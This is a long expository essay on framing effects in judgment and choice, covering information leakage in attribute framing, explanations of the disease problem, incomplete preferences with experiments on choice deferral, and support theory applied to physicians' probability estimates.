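Framing experiments assign participants to frames at random. As McKenzie and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper, this makes the wording uninformative about the player or the treatment, so a participant who draws a conclusion from it has been misled.

They answer that participants bring to the laboratory habits that serve them well outside it. They compare framing effects to an illusion devised by psychologist Roger Shepard, a drawing of two tables whose tops have identical dimensions on the page. The left table looks longer and narrower because its legs and angle suggest that it stretches away from the viewer, and a real table that projected this image would be longer. One man who lost his sight at age three and regained it forty years later does not see the illusion, but his vision is worse than other people's because he has trouble seeing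 depth.

Following the psychologist David Funder, McKenzie and colleagues distinguish errors, which violate a norm in the laboratory, from mistakes, which have consequences in ordinary life. The table illusion is an error that comes from a useful ability. McKenzie and colleagues claim that attribute framing usually isn't even an error. This seems fair for someone who reads a single frame and hasn't been told how the experimenter chose it. What she can reasonably believe depends on her own evidence, and she has no evidence that the wording is random.

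Information leakage no longer excuses a listener's different responses to equivalent descriptions if she learns that a coin toss picked the words, and the excuse weakens when she can see both descriptions. In the beef experiment, most of those who had given different ratings kept them even after seeing the two descriptions side by side. Unless they imagined two packets described by two different people, they now had the same information for both ratings. Information leakage might explain why they first gave different ratings, but it can hardly justify keeping them.

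Outside the laboratory, frames can be uninformative for a different reason. If every supermarket labels its beef by how lean it is, because lean beef sells, the word "lean" on a packet doesn't indicate how that packet compares with the others. A shopper who is still swayed by it is making a mistake in Funder's sense. In a conference poster, Leong (2018) reports some evidence that people can adjust. When speakers and listeners had conflicting interests, speakers no longer chose frames consistently, and listeners no longer drew systematically different inferences from them. Shoppers may not be equally wary of labels, since a label doesn't make it explicit that the seller's interests differ from theirs.

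### Reacting without inferring

Another objection is that listeners may not infer anything. Irwin Levin and colleagues proposed the traditional explanation in the 1980s, that "lean" calls up pleasant associations and "fat" unpleasant ones, and that these influence people's judgment. This might be why people in one of Levin's experiments rated "75% lean" beef as tastier and less greasy than "25% fat" beef. According to another account, query theory, the frame affects which considerations people look for first. Someone who reads "lean" starts by thinking of good things about the beef, and thinks of more of them before answering. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) provides evidence that attention and the pleasantness of associations both contribute.

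If either account is right, people's ratings happen to move in the direction that a good inference would justify, but they don't result from an inference. Reaching a sensible conclusion because one likes the sound of a word does not make a person reasonable.

Sher and McKenzie think that people's inferences from frames are largely unconscious. They remark that few researchers would have found framing effects troubling if the frames had obviously carried different information. But an unconscious inference is hard to tell apart from an association, and asking people which one they made does not help.

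The two explanations predict different responses when the wording is no longer informative. Someone who makes inferences from "made" and "missed" should stop responding to them once she knows how good the other players are or has reason to distrust the speaker, whereas someone who merely likes the word "made" should keep responding to it. The basketball quiz and Leong's poster both support the inference explanation. The dice results support it too, because black and white had no pleasant or unpleasant associations that could have guided people's descriptions.

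Leong and colleagues admit that the explanations can be combined. Pleasant associations with "made" might lead people to think the player is better than most, and so to give a lower estimate for typical players. They consider combining them unnecessary because the inferences are so strong in neutral cases like the dice and the water, but they don't rule it out.

The experimenters also asked modelers, but not controls, to estimate what was typical, so the controls may never have thought about other players. The experiment shows that people draw these inferences when prompted, and that ratings change when people are told the result. It is less direct evidence about what an ordinary participant does when she reads one sentence and moves a slider.

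### How much of the effect is reasonable

Even if inference is part of the explanation, it may not justify the whole effect. Among people who answered every quiz question correctly, an estimated gap of about half a point remained. Information leakage could explain this gap, because the frame can still reveal the speaker's opinion of the player to someone who knows the statistics. The gap might equally be due to associations and attention.

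A listener can be right to respond to a speaker's choice of words and still respond too strongly. In the invented Bayes example, the ratings should have differed by exactly 1.3 points, so a listener whose ratings differed by three points would be overreacting to real information. To judge whether the controls' gap of 1.5 points was too large, researchers would need to know how often real recruiters say "made" of good players and of bad ones, which the experiments with students do not measure. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies the general pattern, in which people prefer whatever the speaker describes in positive terms.

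Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further, presenting framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that popular books about human irrationality have overlooked the evidence that people infer information from how a message is framed. They are right about the popular books, but the general claim is too strong for equivalence framing, because the evidence comes mostly from descriptions of a single property. Sher and McKenzie themselves say they do not know whether important information leaks in the disease problem, where each version describes both programmes in the same terms.

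### What the defence leaves open

Where the defence succeeds, it undermines the argument from framing effects to missing preferences. The students who read "made" and those who read "missed" had different evidence about how the player compared with others. Their different ratings are therefore no more a sign of indeterminacy than changing one's mind about a rally after hearing that it might turn violent.

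It does not follow that they already had an opinion of the player, and McKenzie and colleagues, who defend constructed preferences, do not claim that they did. Perception works similarly. People have no stored belief about the length of a table they have never seen, yet most judge it quite well when they look.

The basketball experiment is consistent with this account. The player was fictional, so none of the students had heard of him before they opened the file. They worked out his value from a percentage, a choice of verb and an interest in high scorers that the instructions had given them.

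## Can the disease problem be defended too?

Information leakage is hard to apply to the disease problem because each version describes both programmes in the same terms. An official who describes both the sure programme and the gamble in terms of lives saved has spoken well of both, so a listener has no obvious reason to favour either.

McKenzie and colleagues concede that defending the usual choices would require showing that whatever leads speakers to talk about lives saved is also a good reason to choose the sure programme, and that whatever leads them to talk about deaths is a good reason to gamble. They know of no research that establishes this, though Sher and McKenzie reported some suggestive findings in 2008.

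Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, point to two studies in which the wording changed how positively people rated the sure programme but not how they rated the gamble. That makes sense, because the gamble's description includes both a good and a bad outcome in either wording. The disease problem might then be defended as a complicated case of attribute framing, in which the speaker's choice of words is a comment on the sure programme alone. But this defence would still need evidence that speakers talk about lives saved when they have reason to favour that programme.

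Most critics have instead argued that the two versions do not describe the same options. They oppose the explanation that people understand the options correctly and still choose differently between the versions.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a "value function" describes how good or bad each gain or loss seems to them. The function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so the second hundred lives saved add less value than the first hundred, and the second hundred deaths add less pain than the first. It is also steeper for losses, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

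In the disease problem, "saved" prompts people to compare each outcome with all 600 dying, and "die" prompts them to compare it with nobody dying. Suppose the value of saving *x* lives is √*x* and the value of losing *x* lives is −2√*x*.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Deaths | −2√400 = −40 | 2/3 × −2√600 ≈ −32.7 |

The sure programme has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second, which matches what most people chose in 1981. Square roots exaggerate the curvature, however. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates use a power of 0.88 instead of the square root and 2.25 instead of 2. With these, the sure programme gets 106 and the gamble 93 for lives saved, and −439 and −418 for deaths, so the order is the same but the differences are proportionally much smaller.

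The steepness of the function for losses plays no part in this result, because it multiplies both values in the second row by the same number. The curvature does the work. (Prospect theory also assumes that people weight probabilities unevenly, which can add to the effect, but the example ignores this.)

None of this excuses anyone, because prospect theory describes people who know what each programme will do but value the same outcome differently when the wording changes their reference point.

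Some evidence also conflicts with prospect theory. Its 1992 version predicts that people will seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses when the probabilities are low, but Kühberger and colleagues did not find this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis. Müller-Trede and colleagues found in 2018 that switching from numbers of lives to percentages also changes the framing pattern. McKenzie and colleagues take this to mean that the risk attitudes in prospect theory may come from how people handle numbers in laboratory tasks. A third of 600 people is 200 people, so if writing the quantity differently changes people's attitude to risk, we may learn little from the theory's curve about how much they value lives.

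### Exactly 200 or at least 200

The psychologist David Mandel argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015) that researchers have relied on a "proof by arithmetic" to show that the two sure programmes are equivalent. The subtraction works only if participants take both numbers as exact. Linguists agree that number words can also mean "at least" or "at most". If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the programme leaves between 200 and 600 survivors. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, it leaves between 0 and 200. The gamble saves 200 on average, so it would be sensible to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

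In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone, then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent said "at least", 30 percent "exactly" and 6 percent "at most". Only those who had read it as "at least" showed a framing effect.

He also reports that context changes these readings. When the disease problem included the explanation that there were only 200 doses of vaccine, 71 percent took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64 percent took "400 die" to mean at least 400. These readings are equivalent, since if at most 200 of the 600 survive, at least 400 die. The framing effect had already disappeared when Jou and colleagues used this explanation in 1996, as Mandel's account predicts.

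A weakness of the war-zone experiment is that participants reported right after choosing how they had read the number. Claus and Walch suggest that some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. When Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question in a 2022 experiment, 79 percent said they had taken the numbers as exact, and those people showed a framing effect too.

A more direct test is to add the word "exactly". Mandel did this in another experiment with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58 percent chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 26 percent when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but groups this small give a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The second result is therefore compatible with no framing effect or with one as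 large as the first.

The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with the word "exactly" added and about 98 people per group. They report a strong framing effect in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the Data Colada blog. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also uses "exactly" when he runs the disease problem in class. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and 25 percent in the deaths version. Claus and Walch gave 52 students both versions of a war-zone problem that used the German word for "exactly". In one version 52 percent chose the sure option, and in the other 35 percent did.

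In 2016, Chick, Reyna and Corbin went further by training participants to read the numbers as exact and to fill in whatever the description left out. They checked participants' understanding before and after the task and excluded anyone who still read the numbers differently. The remaining participants showed a framing effect.

Claus and Walch also compared the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most". Both set an upper limit, so both should reverse the usual effect if people respond only to the range of possible outcomes. At most 200 saved means 200 survivors or fewer, while at most 400 deaths means 200 survivors or more. The results for 101 students were:

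| Wording of the sure option | Chose it when reading about lives saved | Chose it when reading about deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Up to" | 59% | 45% |
| "At most" | 42% | 56% |

Only "at most" reversed the effect. Claus and Walch think this is because the phrase draws attention to the people who will not be saved, or who will not die. The difference between the two phrases barely reached statistical significance, but it suggests that the tone of a description matters as well as the numbers it allows.

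Some people probably do read "200" as "at least 200", and they have a good excuse for choosing differently when the problem is reworded. But the experiments with "exactly" make it unlikely that this reading produces most of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar effects occur in choices between sums of money, where people are unlikely to expect more than they were promised.

### Different meanings

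The linguist Bart Geurts argued in 2011 that the two sentences differ in meaning even if the numbers are exact. If they meant the same thing, swapping one for the other within a longer sentence wouldn't change the longer sentence's meaning. Yet "it's good that 200 people will be saved" sounds humane and "it's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous. Geurts later traced such differences to the alternatives that each sentence brings to mind. Saving 200 people is good compared with saving fewer, while calling 400 deaths good seems to imply that fewer deaths would be worse.

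Geurts is right that the sentences are not synonyms. But participants have to choose a programme, and it is not clear why a difference in meaning should affect that choice if both sentences give the same information about what will happen. McKenzie and colleagues make this reply, and it seems decisive unless participants can learn something about the programmes from the difference in meaning.

### What happens to the other 400

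The original problem states both possible results of the gamble but only half the result of the sure programme. In the lives-saved version, participants read nothing about the other 400 people, and in the deaths version they read nothing about the other 200. In 1995 Anton Kühberger added the missing half, so that participants read, for example, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, and the framing effect disappeared. His versions still differed in wording, unlike those in Druckman's later experiment, which put "saved" and "die" in the same sentence.

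Mandel found the same when he completed the options in his war-zone problem. The share of people who read the number as "at least" fell from 64 to 24 percent, and 59 percent now read it as exact. He concludes that the ambiguity had been producing the effect. But completing the description both settles what the number means and puts the good and bad results side by side. Adding "exactly" only settles what the number means, and the effect usually remains, so putting the results side by side probably matters more.

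Later and larger experiments suggest that completing the descriptions shrinks the effect without removing it. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard descriptions, participants chose the gamble 23.8 percent of the time in the gain version and 47.5 percent in the loss version. When they read both halves of every outcome, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent, so the gap fell from about 24 points to 10. Most earlier experiments with complete descriptions had fewer than 100 participants, too few to detect a 10-point gap reliably.

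### Some saved or none saved

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain the effect with fuzzy-trace theory. They think that people remember both the precise details of what they read and its "gist", and that they decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes the options. In the lives-saved version, the sure programme becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". Saving some people is better than saving nobody, so people choose the sure programme. In the deaths version, the options become "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will die", and people choose the gamble because nobody dying is better than some people dying.

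If this is right, the effect depends on the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. Prospect theory gives that part a value of zero, so leaving it out should make no difference. Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested the two theories in 2010 by removing parts of the gamble's description, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*. DeKay included the same comparisons. The table shows how often people chose the gamble, averaged over all four problems.

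| Description of the gamble | Gain version | Loss version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both results (standard) | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Only the result in which everyone is saved, or everyone dies | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Only the result in which nobody is saved, or nobody dies | 11.3% | 82.3% |

The usual effect disappeared when participants did not see the "nobody" result, and the gap grew to 71 points when they saw only that result. This is strong evidence against prospect theory as a complete explanation, because the theory does not cover how people interpret missing information.

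The results fit fuzzy-trace theory well, but they fit a simpler idea almost as well, one that doesn't assume people turn numbers into "some". Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015 that people prefer whichever description sounds better overall. "200 people will be saved" is purely good, "400 people will die" is purely bad, and the full description of the gamble is mixed. Removing the gamble's bad part makes it sound as good as the sure programme in the gain version, and removing its good part makes it sound as bad as the sure programme in the loss version.

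Fuzzy-trace theory is also less of a rival to Mandel's first account than it seems. For "all 600 people will be saved" to count as "some people will be saved", "some" must mean "some and possibly all". Critics have pointed out that the gist of the sure programme is then "some and possibly all will be saved" in one version and "some and possibly all will die" in the other, and those aren't equivalent.

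### How much each account explains

In DeKay's experiment, completing the descriptions removed 14 points of the 24-point gap, or nearly 60 percent. That percentage is rough because only 118 people saw the standard descriptions. Those 14 points are also the part of the effect that fuzzy-trace theory and Tombu and Mandel's account explain best, and the "at least" reading may contribute to them.

None of these accounts, in its usual form, predicts the remaining 10 points. DeKay can explain them by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". If a purely good description scores +1 and a purely bad one −1, the data fit best when "400 people will not be saved" scores only −0.23. The complete description of the sure programme then averages (1 − 0.23) / 2, or about +0.39, in the gain version. In the loss version, where "200 people will not die" is only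 faintly good, it averages −0.39. The gamble scores zero in both. DeKay had not planned this analysis, but the same scores fit the data from an earlier experiment. Prospect theory might explain the remaining gap too, if people still adopt different reference points for "saved" and "die" when the descriptions are complete.

Whether people are at fault depends on which explanation is correct. Someone who believes that more than 200 people may be saved has a different belief about the programme, and it is reasonable for her to choose accordingly. Someone who notices only the good half of an outcome has no such excuse, because she has all the information she needs to work out the other half. Most of the effect seems to be of this second kind, so people's choices in the disease problem are harder to defend than their ratings of beef and basketball players.

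Completing the descriptions also doesn't show that the people it affects had a determinate preference all along. The calculation used for the 1981 figures implies that between 10 and 60 percent of people would answer the two complete versions differently. These people have read how many will live and how many will die. If their choices are still reasonable, it must be because a reasonable person can lack a preference between the two programmes.

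## Can a person have real preferences that leave some choices open?

Someone who chooses the sure programme in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other has made a mistake only if one programme was better by her own standards. Economists usually take this for granted because they assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

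McKenzie and colleagues explain how the charge of error depends on this assumption. Suppose a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Exact ties are rare, so one of her options will usually be best for her. If the wording gives her no relevant information, the same option is best under either description. If she chooses differently under the two descriptions, at least one of her choices must have been worse than the alternative.

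Without completeness, this reasoning fails. If she does not rank the two options, she can choose one today and the other tomorrow without giving up something she prefers. McKenzie and colleagues see no good argument that a rational person must rank everything. Completeness would require the owner of the hat to have one exact price, preferring any larger sum to the hat and the hat to any smaller sum. They know of no evidence that people have such prices, and deny that a theory of rational choice can determine how precise a person's values should be.

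### A slightly better option

Having no preference between two options is easily confused with being indifferent between them. One way to tell them apart is to improve, or "sweeten", one option slightly. Suppose the owner has no preference between her hat and $15. If she is exactly indifferent, she must prefer $16 to the hat, because she prefers $16 to $15. If she still has no preference when the offer rises to $16, she was never indifferent.

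McKenzie and colleagues give an example with two attributes. Suppose someone scores flats on location and size, and a point of location is worth between two and three points of size to her, with no exact figure. A flat that scores 5 on both has a total value of 5*w* + 5, where *w* is the weight she gives to location.

| Weight on location | Flat (5, 5) | Flat (4, 6) | Flat (4, 7.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
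| 2 | 15 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |

She determinately prefers the (5, 5) flat to the (4, 6) flat because it scores higher overall at every weight she might use. Compared with a (4, 7.5) flat, it scores higher at some weights and lower at others, so her values do not rank the two. They still do not rank them if the second flat is slightly larger, at (4, 7.6). If the second flat has a location score of 4, she prefers the (5, 5) flat when the second flat's size score is below 7, and prefers the second flat when its size score is above 8. Her preferences leave the choice open only when that size score is between 7 and 8.

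Researchers could apply the same test to the disease problem by having the sure programme save 201 people. Anyone who had been exactly indifferent would now choose it under both wordings, so if the framing effect persisted, indifference could not explain it. But the effect would also persist if people had a firm preference and one of the wordings misled them, so the test cannot distinguish a missing preference from a mistake. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats framing effects as evidence that people lack a clear preference between some options, and that interpretation faces this difficulty.

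Incompleteness also doesn't explain why most people move in the same direction when the description changes, since they wouldn't if they chose at random. Something else must influence the choice, such as which description sounds better. But if a person's preferences leave the choice open, they may lose nothing by choosing the option that sounds better.

### Choosing without a preference

A series of such choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she lives in the (4, 7.6) flat and swaps it for the (5, 5) flat, which she ranks neither above nor below it. She then swaps that for the (4, 7.5) flat, since again she has no reason to refuse. Her new flat is just like her original one but slightly smaller.

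Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, therefore divide the theory of rational choice into two parts. Preference theory concerns how a person's values rank the options. What they call implementation theory concerns how she should choose when her values do not settle the matter. They discuss two policies that would protect her from the bad series of swaps:

- Keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. She would refuse the first swap.
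- Treat your past choices as precedents. Having given up the (4, 7.6) flat for the (5, 5) flat, she acts as if she prefers the latter. Since (4, 7.6) is better than (4, 7.5), she refuses the second swap.

The second policy gives a reason for the pattern that Ariely and colleagues called coherent arbitrariness. If someone's first price for a bottle of wine was arbitrary, she does well to make her later prices fit it. Many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students were probably consistent on the disease problem because they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which the policy makes sensible if they had no preference.

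In a supplement to the paper, Sher and colleagues compare these policies in computer simulations. Each simulated person owns two goods with two attributes, and prefers one good to another only if it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. Over 50 rounds, she receives random offers to swap one of her goods. Across a million runs, people who followed precedents often ended up definitely better off than people who chose at random when they had no preference, and never definitely worse off. People who kept what they had did almost as well as those who followed precedents, ending up definitely worse off in only 0.34 percent of runs. But when people had a 10 percent chance of forgetting each precedent in every round, keeping what they had became clearly the better policy.

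The economist Michael Mandler defends a similar view in *Economics without Preferences* (2025). In the introduction, he argues that people who have no preference between some options endanger their own goals if they choose arbitrarily, and that the most obvious protection is to stick with the status quo. Status quo bias, which behavioural economists regard as irrational, would then be a sensible precaution.

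Researchers in AI alignment have also disputed whether these precautions are enough. John Wentworth once argued that there is nothing wrong with an agent that will never trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, which claims that incomplete preferences do commit an agent to a strategy that is worse than another by the agent's own standards. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems meant to show that incomplete preferences need not do this. With the flats, for example, someone who refuses to swap (4, 7.5) for (5, 5) may miss a later chance to swap (5, 5) for (4, 7.6), but she can avoid this loss if she looks ahead.

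Sher and colleagues also looked for this caution in people. They showed 464 students a picture of a university mug and asked each to complete one of four sentences with an amount of money.

| Sentence | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| I would sell the mug for any amount above ... | $11.23 |
| I would buy the mug for any amount below ... | $7.02 |
| I would take the money rather than the mug for any amount above ... | $9.50 |
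| I would take the mug rather than the money for any amount below ... | $7.36 |

Researchers usually explain the gap between selling and buying prices by loss aversion, meaning that people dislike giving up a mug more than they like getting one. But students in the last two groups did not own the mug, and the two groups' answers still differed by $2.14, about half the gap between sellers and buyers. Sher and colleagues think the students were reluctant to commit themselves at prices where their values left the choice open. That fits the data well, although students who had an exact value for the mug but weren't sure what it was might have been just as cautious.

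### When people do not have to choose

Most experiments make people choose, so someone with no preference looks the same as someone with a weak one. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) offered students at the University of St Andrews 26 different selections from five headsets, which had similar prices but different strengths. One group of 128 had to choose a headset every time. Another group of 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now", knowing that this might cost them £1 in one experiment or 50p in the other.

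About a third of the second group (54 people) postponed at least one choice, and on average they postponed nearly half. One participant preferred two of the headsets, *v* and *z*, to two others, but would not choose between *v* and *z*. When all four were on offer, she again declined to choose. Her answers are fully consistent if she had firm preferences about most of these headsets but none between *v* and *z*.

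Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models of each person's answers. The first assumes that people have complete preferences and always choose their favourite option, while the second assumes that their preferences are incomplete and that they choose only when one option is better than all the rest. The second model fitted better for 29 percent of the people who were free to postpone choosing, and for 81 percent of those who did postpone. The 81 percent is limited evidence for incomplete preferences, because the first model never predicts postponement and so is bound to fit these people badly. The second model perfectly fitted the answers of 30 percent of the people who postponed.

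People who could postpone also contradicted themselves less. Seventy-one percent of them made fully consistent choices, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the figures were 61 and 57 percent, so most of the difference disappeared. A questionnaire about indecisiveness provides better evidence. Among the most indecisive third of participants, 47 percent were consistent when they had to choose and 78 percent when they could postpone. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 percent.

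Postponing a choice does not prove that someone lacks a preference, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In their first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have been paying for information. But people postponed about as often in the second experiment, which offered no such chance. A person might also have a preference that she has not yet worked out, in which case her values and beliefs settle which option is best but she cannot tell which one it is. McKenzie and colleagues call this epistemic incompleteness.

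Another experiment separates indifference from indecision by letting people select several options. Someone happy with either of two headsets can select both, and someone who cannot compare them can avoid choosing, at a small expected cost. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, found that complete preferences best explained the choices of 33 percent of participants and incomplete preferences those of 22 percent. None of the models fit the remaining participants, roughly 45 percent, well.

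These experiments suggest that between a fifth and a third of people have incomplete preferences about ordinary goods. The true share could be higher, since someone with no preference may pick an option to avoid the cost of postponing. But incomplete preferences cannot excuse every inconsistency. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that failures of completeness and transitivity appear together in people's choices under uncertainty. Someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is still inconsistent, even if she also has no view about D.

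### Imprecise values and conflicting values

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person's values might leave a choice open. The values can be imprecise, like the weight given to location in the example of the flats, or they can conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The student might know exactly what he owed to his country and to his mother, yet have no principle for deciding between them.

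Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think conflicts like this pervade everyday life. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other scores 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no common scale for weighing 22 points of research against 3 points of teaching, so the university has to decide which value to go by. Trade-offs are possible within a single value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a lot of one can make up for a little less of the other.

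This seems too strong. If the candidates scored 41 and 40 for research, and 1 and 10 for teaching, hardly any university that cared about both would struggle to choose. People who cannot give an exact rate of exchange between two values can still recognise a bad trade. Walasek and Brown also set aside choices between gambles, so their argument does not directly concern the disease problem. But a participant in that problem could still face a conflict between making sure that some people survive and preserving the chance that everyone does.

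### Macbeth's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can rationally prefer an option under one description and reject it under another while knowing that it is the same option. His main example in *Rational framing effects* (2022) is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty. Macbeth knows that bravely taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical". He thinks they can be appropriate because each description draws attention to real reasons, and a person facing a hard decision should consider it from more than one side.

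He also describes more ordinary uses for the idea. People can strengthen their self-control by deliberately redescribing a temptation and the long-term goal it threatens. Opponents in a deadlocked argument may make progress if each learns to see the matter as the other does, which requires holding incompatible descriptions in mind at once.

Macbeth has no obvious excuse under Fisher's careful version of invariance, because he knows that both descriptions refer to one act and he learns nothing new about its circumstances from either. Fisher might reply that Macbeth should weigh his loyalty and ambition together and reach one verdict on the act, however he describes it. Bermúdez would presumably answer that this assumes there is a verdict to reach.

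Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, suggest that Bermúdez's case becomes clearer as part of a wider criticism of completeness. On this reading, Macbeth has two ways of evaluating the murder and has not settled how to decide between them. The murder is worse than doing his duty in terms of loyalty, but better in terms of ambition. He has no preference all things considered, so his preferences are not circular.

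That account is more cautious than Bermúdez's, and probably better. Macbeth must either kill the king or let him live, however he describes the choice. If, all things considered, he really preferred the murder and also preferred doing his duty, it is hard to see how these preferences could guide him. But he can think about the murder under both descriptions without having made up his mind. The account therefore keeps the most plausible part of Bermúdez's view, that redescribing a choice can be part of reasoning well about it.

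Neither account helps participants in the disease problem much. Bermúdez himself treats it as a simpler case, in which the wording prompts a response without such reflection. Someone who reads only about lives saved has not looked at the problem from two sides.

### Two choices that go badly together

Tversky and Kahneman used a pair of choices to show that inconsistency can cost people $10, and their result is a harder test for the defence. Seventy-three percent of people took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, but accepted a 75% chance of losing $1,000 rather than a sure loss of $750.

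The two choices are almost the same choice from different starting points. If we subtract $1,000 from every outcome of the first, it becomes a choice between a sure loss of $760 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In effect, most people accepted a sure loss of $760 when they were first given $1,000, but refused a sure loss of $750 when they were not.

A person's values may not settle how much risk to take with such sums. If so, their preferences are incomplete, and either option is acceptable in each choice considered separately. But of the four ways to combine the two choices, only one is worse than another combination whatever happens. Nearly three-quarters of people chose it, whereas someone who tossed a coin for each choice would end up with it a quarter of the time.

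People here violate dominance, a principle that does not assume preferences are complete. McKenzie and colleagues reply that the error lies only in the two choices taken together. If different people had made each choice, as in most framing experiments, nobody would have done anything wrong. They add that in more familiar situations people may avoid the error by carrying earlier choices forward. Participants here would have had to notice that the second choice was the first one shifted by $1,000, which is not easy.

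The reply is fair, but the example shows that people can have a preference that their inconsistent answers don't reveal. Someone who looked only at the separate choices might conclude that people's values left the matter open, but everyone who saw the gambles already combined chose the extra $10.

### How much is left open

On this view, framing effects can show that a person has no preference between two particular options without showing the same about many other pairs. Someone who cannot rank saving 200 people for certain against the gamble may still firmly prefer saving 400 for certain to the gamble, and the gamble to saving 50 for certain.

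Prospect theory, which does not involve missing preferences, also implies that the wording matters only when the options are closely balanced. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, and again ignoring how people weight probabilities, the wording reverses the choice only if the sure programme saves between about 172 and 221 of the 600. The theory predicts that people will choose the gamble in both versions below that range, and the sure programme in both above it. Experimenters who give both options the same average outcome are therefore testing cases where an effect is most likely, whichever explanation is correct.

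The range of choices that a person's preferences leave open varies with the person and the question, and it can be wide. Students with high social security numbers offered more than three times as much for a keyboard as students with low ones. If none of that difference was a mistake or a response to a hint, their values left open most of the prices a shop might plausibly have charged.

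## Do beliefs depend on descriptions as preferences do?

People's estimates of probability change with the description, as their preferences do. But a shopper's values may leave open what a keyboard is worth to her, while whether a patient has appendicitis is a matter of fact, so estimates of its probability can be better or worse. This gives people a reason to settle on one estimate, however the question is worded.

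### Spelling out the possibilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. Someone who knows that either A or B is true, but not both, gives A the probability

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

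The theory's distinctive assumption concerns descriptions that list the parts of an event. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths. But as Koehler, Brenner and Tversky explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997), the longer description should seem to have at least as much support, and the two parts judged separately should have at least as much again:

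s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them think harder about ones they had not.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on 59 physicians at Stanford in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). The physicians read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in her lower right abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the physicians knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

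Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The long list named some of the diagnoses that phrase covered, and physicians who saw it gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%. Both groups had the same facts about the patient, but the long-list group put gastroenteritis at only 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group. The physicians with the short list had surely heard of appendicitis, but they seem not to have fully used what they knew.

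Forgetting can't explain another result. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and asked each about one possible outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |

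Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so the averages should total about 100%, but they total 164%. According to support theory, the physicians gave too little weight to the outcomes the question did not mention. Suppose each outcome has a support of 1 when named, but the other three have a combined support of only 1.5 when lumped together as "something else". Each outcome then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%, and the four add up to 160%.

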